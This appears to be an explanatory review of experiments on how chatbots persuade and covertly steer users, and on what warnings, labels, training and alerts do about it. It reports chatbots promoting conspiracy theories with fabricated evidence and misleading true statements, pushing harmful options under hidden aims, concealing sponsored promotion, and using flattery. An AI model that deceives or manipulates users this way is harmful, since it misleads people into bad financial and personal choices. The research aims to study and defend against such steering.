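Debunking the theory was not consistently more effective than promoting it. With both unrestricted versions of GPT-4o, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and among the newer models, which approach had the larger effect varied. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard GPT-4o still tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations.

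The first experiment gave one sign that the truth helps. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the honest one persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

Participants liked the misleading chatbot better than the honest one, at least with GPT-4o. They rated its arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as more collaborative, and they didn't think it was more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because participants had picked theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. If so, users who judge a chatbot by how helpful and agreeable it seems may trust it most when it is misleading them.

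Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but no less effective at debunking them. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 23 to 6 per cent. In about 15 per cent of these conversations it did not advocate the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even without this instruction, GPT-5.2 followed the order to promote a theory only about a fifth of the time. It mostly argued against the theory instead, and lowered people's belief by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that usually does not follow such orders, but users cannot control whether they do.

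Even the restricted GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by picking the suggestive ones, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side so that they seem connected. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. It was common in the unrestricted versions too. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate content, those versions still raised belief by more than 10 points. A bank's chatbot could mislead Sara this way by quoting the fund's five best years and the deposit account's worst. Every figure would be correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

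Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, a second chatbot told the misled participants that they had been deceived and rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the idea with fabricated evidence, and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

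However, the conditions for the correction were nearly ideal. It came immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and included an admission that the first chatbot had been misleading. People steered by a commercial chatbot will rarely get any of this, because someone must first know about the deception to correct it.

What people believed also differed from what they were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, and none of those rises was statistically clear. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. The posts were mock-ups, but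 the gap is a reason to measure what people do as well as what they think.

### Feelings and hidden aims

A chatbot can put emotional pressure on users without making false claims. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of an assistant on 233 participants. The first was neutral and tried to serve the user. The second secretly aimed to move the user towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim, along with a set of established psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency.

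Participants faced imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Every decision had one good option and three bad ones. In the financial scenarios, the bad options were products that did not exist, were more than the person needed, or would make them dependent. In the emotional scenarios, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant, and the researchers counted how often they switched to a bad one.

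| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option: money | Switched to a harmful option: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives different financial figures for two of the assistants, 35.8 per cent for the neutral one and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. The manipulative assistants also made people less likely to improve their choices. In the financial scenarios, 31.7 per cent of choices moved to the best option after people talked with the neutral assistant, compared with only about 5 per cent after they talked with either manipulative assistant.

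The added tactics made no difference to how often people switched, possibly because a capable model with an aim already chooses its own ways of pursuing it. This result mostly agrees with Google DeepMind's much larger experiments with Gemini. Sabour and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect, because testing two kinds of decision and three assistants left only about 39 people in each group. The choices also had no real consequences.

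In the emotional scenarios, the assistant equipped with tactics tried to make the user feel good in 45.8 per cent of its replies and guilty in 5.1 per cent. In the financial scenarios, it relied more on changing the subject and justifying the bad option. At least three quarters of participants in every group described their assistant as helpful. A user on guard against threats and guilt trips would miss most of these tactics, and would need to watch for a warm conversation that leaves out the best option.

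People held on to good choices more often in emotional matters than in financial ones. Sabour and colleagues think people may trust an AI's apparent objectivity about numbers but rely on their own intuition about relationships. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit Sara's case, since she went to the chatbot because she lacked intuitions about funds.

### From opinion to action

A bank gains little from changing a customer's opinion of a fund unless she also moves her money. The most direct evidence on whether chatbots change what people do comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature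 counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive campaign updates.

The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. They raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a neutral topic. Participants also became more likely to donate to the organisation behind the petition.

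The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, although a modest link could easily go undetected with so few cases.

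Packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight ways to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and asking for small commitments before larger ones added 20.6. A prompt that let the model mix all the techniques, including emotional appeals and warnings about later regret, added 23.7. The range of effects is narrow, so getting people into the conversation may matter more than what the chatbot does during it.

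Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A chatbot can therefore change what someone does without changing her mind. It only has to get her to act on a sympathy she already has, so nothing it says will clash with her views and put her on her guard.

The pattern was similar for charitable donations, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested in the last of the human-versus-AI experiments. They gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with a control chat, a conversation with a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three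 times as much. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to donate than the canvassers did, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Information about what an act will achieve can apparently move people to do it, even if facts about the wider issue do less. The effect did not last here either, and the conversation had no detectable influence on what participants gave from a new bonus about four and a half months later. But an influence that lasts ten minutes can be enough when the decision is final, as with a donation or a transfer into a fund with an exit fee.

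Signing and giving both happened within minutes of the chat, but advice takes longer to act on. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group. The 16-point difference is a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the 75.6 per cent figure, though all of these results are self-reported.

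Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable drop in compliance when the advice was more consequential or harder to reverse. Participants followed the advice even though the researchers had told them that it came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution.

GPT-4o had no hidden aim in this experiment, and its advice was rarely unsafe. Following the advice was usually reasonable, though it brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. The result shows how much an operator could gain by biasing the advice, since users who routinely act on a chatbot's suggestions need little persuading.

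### How much personal information adds

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the information the chatbot had about each person, and the evidence on the effect of this is conflicting. When GPT-4o had participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers, 77.7 per cent reported following its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it did not. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 8 percentage points.

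The gain looks even smaller in politics, at under half a point in the large British study described earlier. But a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues was more worrying. They had ChatGPT tailor its messages to people's personality or political outlook, in marketing and health as well as politics. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the tailored messages influenced people significantly more than generic ones, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate.

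The studies measured different outcomes and covered different topics. One of the outcomes in Matz's work was how persuasive people thought a message was, and a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. A good argument about mortgage policy may work on most people whatever their age or personality, but career advice is of little use unless it fits the person's situation. People may therefore have followed personalised advice more often partly because it was better advice. That would be a benefit of personalisation, though a dishonest operator could use it too.

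*Tailored to you* adds a result about time. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a Google model every day for five days. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire. People's sense of how competent, useful and close to them the chatbot was depended mainly on how many times they had talked to it, and much less on whether it had any information about them. Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice. Deleting a chatbot's stored memories might therefore do less to protect a user than she expects, if familiarity grows anyway. (How attachment to a chatbot affects resistance is a separate matter, which comes later.)

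On present evidence, personalisation has a small effect on political opinions and possibly a somewhat larger one on purchases and personal decisions. The case that worries people most remains largely untested. None of these experiments both told a chatbot about a user's private fear, such as Sara's dread of being poor in old age, and gave it a reason to exploit that fear.

### Why people argue back less

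Unlike the other influences, the last one depends on the user rather than on what the chatbot does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite of each person's initial view, but some people believed they were talking to another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

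The reason seems to be that people see no point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is programmed and fixed. When another person disagrees with us, we usually want to defend our view and change their mind, but Tomaino found that this urge is weaker with an AI.

Few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, so the effect may be smaller on subjects they care more about. The effect also cannot explain all of the AI's lead over human persuaders, because participants in that contest did not know whether their partner was an AI or a person. Some may have guessed, because an AI can write 300 words much faster than a person can type them.

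Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's long, instant replies may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments than a human's short, slow ones. They are cautious about this explanation because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, whereas the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, whether or not the chatbot was telling the truth.

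Users are often right to believe that they can't change a chatbot's position. If the bank's system prompt tells the chatbot to recommend the fund, nothing Sara says will change that instruction. But arguing would still help her, because to object to a claim she has to search her memory for reasons against it. She may find some, such as that she will need the money next year. If she stays silent because she thinks arguing is pointless, she won't search for those reasons.

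## Whether users notice that they are being steered

Sara can argue with the bank's chatbot only if something makes her doubt it. Customers expect a bank's chatbot to recommend funds, so steering is harder to spot there than in Grok's remarks about South Africa. The most direct evidence on whether people notice this kind of steering comes from two experiments in which a chatbot helped participants choose a book.

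### The sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly chose one in five of the books it showed them to be sponsored, in most cases without telling them. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and without any steering people would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

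One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. A second group used a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these groups got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels, and another used a chatbot also instructed to hide what it was doing. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models, and the choice of model made no detectable difference.

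Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
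| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. In the group with the openly persuading chatbot, 247 of 404 people chose a sponsored book and only 90 reported any bias. So at least 157 people, or 39 per cent of the group, chose a sponsored book and reported no bias.

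The few who noticed were usually right, since 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Most people missed the steering because they never became suspicious, not because they suspected the wrong books. In the search group, only 24 per cent of the named books were sponsored, which is close to what guessing would give.

The labelled group's answers are harder to interpret. The researchers had told these people that the chatbot would promote some books, yet 60 per cent of them reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that "bias" was the wrong word for openly announced promotion, in which case more of them knew about the steering than their answers suggest. The other groups' answers probably overstate their awareness, because a question about bias prompts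 people to think of it, and fewer may have been suspicious while they were still choosing.

### What hiding costs the operator

The chatbot told to hide its intent was harder to notice than the one that persuaded openly, but it also persuaded fewer people. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the open one led to about 34 more sponsored choices and about 12 more reports of bias per 100 people. The one that hid its intent led to about 14 more sponsored choices and about 4 more reports of bias. The share of people who reported bias in that group was statistically indistinguishable from the share in the two groups without persuasion.

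Salvi and colleagues explain the loss by the tactics that the chatbot cut back on. They had three language models check every book description for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. When the chatbot persuaded openly, it tied sponsored books to the reader's own tastes more often than other books, by 65 percentage points. When it was told to hide its persuasion, the gap fell to 33 points. It also almost stopped giving rival books flat, perfunctory descriptions, which it had often done when persuading openly. Its descriptions of sponsored books went from 67 words longer than those of other books to 29 words longer. Once the researchers accounted for these and similar changes in wording, hardly any of the difference in persuasion remained.

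An operator therefore has to give up some influence to avoid suspicion. A seller who will never see the customer again might risk being noticed, while Sara's bank, which wants to keep her for decades, might prefer the subtler version, even though it is less persuasive. People still chose sponsored books almost twice as often with that version as with the search page. The experiment tested only one instruction to be subtle, and a developer who trained a model to be both persuasive and inconspicuous might lose less influence.

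### After the researchers told them

Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. About 38 per cent of those who had talked to the openly persuading chatbot kept the book, compared with 33 per cent of the search group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuading group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar and five switched the other way, so the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points. It fell by about as much in the labelled and hidden groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search page.

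Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because most stood by their choice even after learning how they had been steered. But this is a weak test. In every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book that sold for three to ten dollars, so few can have cared much about their choice. The sponsored books were also as good as the rest, which gave people little reason to regret choosing one. A better test would use a fund with high fees, because people who kept it after learning the truth would lose money.

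### Noticing without resisting

People can resist steering without noticing it, because resisting means choosing as they would have chosen without it. At least 67 people in the persuading group picked an unsponsored book without reporting any bias, perhaps because they liked it more.

The opposite case, in which people notice the steering and follow it anyway, appeared in an earlier experiment. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 528 people in Britain discussed two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, with a shopping assistant running on GPT-4. The system prompt told the assistant to favour one novel without lying, and the favoured novel varied between participants. Participants then said which book they would buy.

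The researchers told participants that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also paid a bonus for correctly answering whether it had tried to influence the choice and in which direction. About 61 per cent said that it had, and nearly all of these named the right book. The other 39 per cent noticed nothing. Werner and colleagues compared the two versions and estimated that 36 per cent of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favoured the other one. The effect may have been somewhat smaller among people who noticed the steering, but it was still clear.

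Far more people noticed the steering here than in the sponsored-books experiment. They had only two books to compare, knew about the seller's motive and could earn money by spotting its influence. The 61 per cent figure may also overstate how many people detected the steering. The assistant steered everyone, so anyone who suspects all chatbots would have counted as having noticed. The experiment included no honest assistant for comparison, so the number of such people is unknown.

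Participants answered the question about steering after they had chosen, so some may have realized they were being steered only when asked. The result therefore does not prove that noticing in time is useless. People who notice may also differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how much they care about novels.

A later experiment comes closer to Sara's situation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. For half of the participants, it framed the same evidence and recommendation around their circumstances and values. In that group, 59 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35 per cent of the others.

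Participants recognised that the AI was tailoring its arguments and reported feeling more influenced. But Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in how trustworthy, intelligent or correct participants thought the AI was. Following its advice was not necessarily a mistake, because the three stocks were about equally good. Participants who had just changed their rankings also had an obvious reason to say they felt influenced. Still, people can know that an adviser has influenced them without thinking less of it.

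The gap between being aware of manipulation and resisting it predates chatbots. In a survey of 406 people reported in *All in one stroke?* (2021), those who were generally more aware of manipulative website designs were no less likely to be influenced by them. With chatbots, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) found that participants flagged flattery only 4 per cent of the time and went along with it 77 per cent of the time.

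Suppose Sara does realise that the chatbot favours the fund. She still remembers the reasons it gave her, some of them good, and she has heard few reasons for leaving her money where it is. To correct for the bias, she would have to know what she would have thought without it, and she can't learn that from the conversation. She may discount the advice too little, or so much that she turns down a fund that suits her. She may also decide that the bank promotes the fund because it is good.

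Some people notice that they are being steered and don't mind. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 adults under 30 about examples of manipulative replies. Most said they would resist the ones they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them, finding them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, where resisting is easier because nothing is at stake.

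### Why steering is hard to see

Users can learn to skip the advertisements on a search page because these have their own space, but a chatbot gives help and promotion in the same voice, often in the same sentence. In one of Werner's conversations, a reader told an assistant promoting *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, that they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admitted that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, but asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something outside one's usual genres. When the reader agreed, it praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood* on that basis.

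A good bookseller might have given any one of those replies. The steering shows only when they are read together, because the assistant turned whatever the reader said into a reason to buy the same book. In the ten minutes participants had, it mentioned the favoured book about 15 times on average and the other about nine, but few people count mentions during a conversation.

Promotion can even make a chatbot's answers seem better. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that either answered normally or worked products into its answers. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. They generally noticed the products, but did not necessarily think of them as advertising. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49 per cent noticed no advertisements. When the researchers revealed the practice,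 people called it manipulative. Similarly, users in *Power of Words* (2025) took covert tactics for extracting private information as signs of a capable, personalised system. One assumed the chatbot was asking for more details so that it could do the task better.

Outside a study, users also have no neutral answer to compare a reply with. Shi and colleagues showed participants two answers to the same question, one manipulative and one neutral. In one example, both answers recommended warm-coloured light for falling asleep, but one added a list of lamps to buy, with prices. Participants readily spotted commercial motives, intrusive questions and false claims to authority. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, even with the neutral answer beside them.

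Without a comparison, users find it especially hard to notice what a chatbot plays down. A reader who sees a dull description of a book will probably conclude that the book is dull. In the sponsored-books experiment, the two tactics most closely tied to users choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to rival books and describing rivals flatly. Other things being equal, users were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to every rival and to no sponsored book than when it treated them alike. The difference for flat descriptions was about 19 points. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have added caveats because a reader was already losing interest in a rival.

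Gushing praise is much easier to spot, but it appeared in almost every description of a sponsored book, so the data cannot show whether it helped. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative tactics did not reliably make Gemini more influential, so users who watch for obvious tactics may catch clumsy chatbots but miss effective ones. They will also suspect some honest chatbots, because an honest assistant will give more praise and a longer description to the book it rates as the best match.

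### False alarms

If most chatbots are honest, most suspicions may be wrong, even when users are better than chance at telling steered conversations from honest ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 200 are steered. Users suspect 20 per cent of the steered conversations and 5 per cent of the honest ones, so they are four times as likely to suspect a steered conversation. They would still be wrong most of the time, because they would suspect 40 steered conversations and 490 honest ones.

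| | Suspected | Not suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 530 | 9,470 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 530 suspicions are right, or about 7.5 per cent. The general formula is:

share of suspicions that are right = *sh* ÷ (*sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

Here *s* is the share of conversations that are steered, *h* is the share of steered conversations that users suspect, and *f* is the share of honest conversations that users suspect.

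Being more suspicious of everything does not make users' suspicions more accurate. If users suspected twice as many conversations of each kind, 40 per cent of steered ones and 10 per cent of honest ones, they would catch 80 steered conversations instead of 40. But they would also wrongly suspect 980 honest ones, and the share of correct suspicions would stay at 7.5 per cent. To be right half the time while still catching 40, they would have to suspect only 40 of the 9,800 honest conversations, or about 0.4 per cent.

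Real users may do worse than the invented ones. In the sponsored-books experiment, 22.3 per cent of people reported bias after talking to the openly persuading chatbot, and 10.7 per cent after talking to the neutral one. At those rates, if 2 per cent of conversations were steered, only about 4 per cent of suspicions would be correct. This comparison is rough, because the neutral chatbot also put sponsored books first. The result also depends heavily on how common steering is. If 20 per cent of the invented conversations were steered, half of the suspicions would be correct.

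Someone who trusted their own suspicions would conclude that 5.3 per cent of conversations were steered, when the true figure is 2 per cent, and would still miss four fifths of the steered conversations. Someone who investigated each suspicion would find nothing wrong more than nine times out of ten. They might reasonably stop checking, which would leave them less protected against real steering.

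Users' suspicion mostly harms honest systems. A user who rejects advice whenever she is suspicious loses about 12 honest answers for every steered one she avoids. That is worth doing only if following a steered answer would harm her more than 12 times as much as losing an honest one. This might be true when she is moving money into a fund with an exit fee, but it almost certainly isn't when she is choosing a novel. A bank also gets little credit for keeping its chatbot honest, since customers suspect 5 per cent of its conversations anyway and would suspect only 20 per cent if it started steering them.

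## What warnings, disclosures and training add

Without help, users miss most attempts to steer them and suspect many honest chatbots. Help can be training about manipulation before a chat, a warning when it begins, or flags on suspicious replies as they appear. Psychologists have studied training the longest, but they have almost never tested it on people who then talk to a manipulative AI.

### Training people in advance

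Inoculation means showing people a weakened form of a manipulative argument or tactic so that they resist the full-strength version later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, the weakened form often combines a warning that somebody may try to change your mind with a refutation of the arguments they are likely to use. In one study, researchers told people that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, then gave them facts to rebut the misinformation before they saw it, which partly protected them. A consumer group could do the same for Sara by quoting a typical sales line, such as "money in a deposit account loses value every day", and explaining what it leaves out.

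McGuire's method requires someone to know the misleading claim in advance, so newer programmes teach people to recognise manipulative tactics instead. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a campaign that ran 90-second videos about emotional language, scapegoating and similar techniques as YouTube ads. The videos reached about 5.4 million people at roughly five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

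Learning to spot tactics does not necessarily make people better at telling truth from falsehood, because it might only make them doubt everything. Researchers separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which measures discrimination as:

*d′* = *z*(share of true items believed) − *z*(share of false items believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose a reader believes 70 of 100 true headlines and 30 of 100 false ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.05. If a course leaves her believing 60 true headlines and 21 false ones, *d′* is 1.06, so she is more suspicious but no more accurate. If she still believes 70 true headlines but only 20 false ones, *d′* rises to 1.37, so the course has made her more accurate.

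An early reanalysis of eight studies suggested that inoculation games only made people more suspicious. A much larger analysis has since contradicted it, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more distrustful overall.

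*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five experiments on a common inoculation lesson about emotional manipulation. The lesson made people better at recognising emotional language, but they became better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health suggests that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that inoculation made people avoid unreliable sources more but did not neutralise the misinformation itself.

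Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested training against falsehoods written by AI. They catalogued the tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a briefing on 13 groups of tactics, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. In an experiment, 749 Americans received one of several briefings or none, then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. The full briefing widened the average gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics (with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80) and hardly at all for claims on familiar ones. Someone like Sara, who knows little about funds, might therefore benefit.

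How long a lesson lasts is less certain. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect immediately. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five longer experiments with 11,759 people. Text and video lessons could still work after a month, the effects of games seemed to fade faster, and reminders designed to strengthen memory helped.

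None of these experiments had people talk to a chatbot that was trying to manipulate them. A live conversation is harder to prepare for than a headline, because the chatbot can change its approach when the user objects. Komissarov proposes letting students experience AI flattery and false confidence for themselves, but says the idea is untested. In one of the few live tests, Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed people on five manipulative tactics before they used a chatbot. The briefed group followed about 60 per cent of its manipulative recommendations, while a group with no briefing followed 71.7 per cent. With only 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

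### Warnings at the start of a chat

A warning can be much shorter than a lesson if users lack only persuasion knowledge. This is a person's understanding of when, how and why someone is trying to persuade them. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that once people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they start to judge the persuader as well as the message.

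In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a four-sentence warning. It explained that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy, while the second used Grok 4.5 and covered one of 15 issues. People who saw the warning changed their views 48.1 per cent less than those who didn't, with an interval from 36.8 to 59.5 per cent.

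The true reduction may be less than half. Without a warning, people moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced this by an average of 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The headline figure instead averages the percentage reductions from 32 comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The warning clearly helped under either method.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which conclusion the chatbot would argue for. Adding this to the general warning made no detectable difference. Overall trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

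Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot from "a campaign promoting this policy". Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. Some participants saw only a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, while others also saw its instructions, including the order to conceal its aim.

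| What participants saw | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

After statistical adjustment, showing people the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.40 to 9.26). The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

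People who saw the instructions said they had argued back more. This may have offset the usual reluctance to argue with an AI that Tomaino's experiments found. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier and did not leave sooner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing back only after measuring opinions, so they cannot show that arguing back caused the resistance.

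AI labels do no better on written messages. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Of the readers told that the author was an AI, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the change in this group's opinions was within about two points, either way, of the change among readers who saw no label.

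Older studies gave a more mixed picture. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes some in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, when the arguments were labelled as AI-written. But people can rate an argument lower and still be persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to participants' physiological signals. After the researchers disclosed this, participants rated the chatbot as much less persuasive, but the shift in their attitudes showed no similar drop. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so it may not have caused the drop in ratings.

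### Alerts during the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a system that puts an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate language model reads each reply, and the dog barks if that model detects one of five tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use each tactic once per task. One group had no protection, two were briefed beforehand, and two received alerts during the chat. One of the briefed groups also had to write an example of a manipulative message, and one of the alerted groups had to type a reply to every alert before continuing.

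| Protection | Followed manipulative recommendations | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alerts reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain. The effect was clearest when users chose between two hotels and the chatbot favoured the more expensive one with worse ratings. Half of the unprotected group picked it, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw dismissible alerts. Yet 80 per cent of all participants flagged no manipulative replies themselves, and those who saw dismissible alerts flagged hardly any. These users may have resisted without consciously recognising the tactics, or they may have seen little point in flagging a reply that an alert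 had just marked.

The mandatory reply is an example of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users stop and commit to a judgment. Forcing steps have reduced people's reliance on AI advice in some one-off decisions, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected this version to work best. They suggest that writing a reply may have distracted users from the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. Users could type anything, so some may have typed a few words just to get past the alert.

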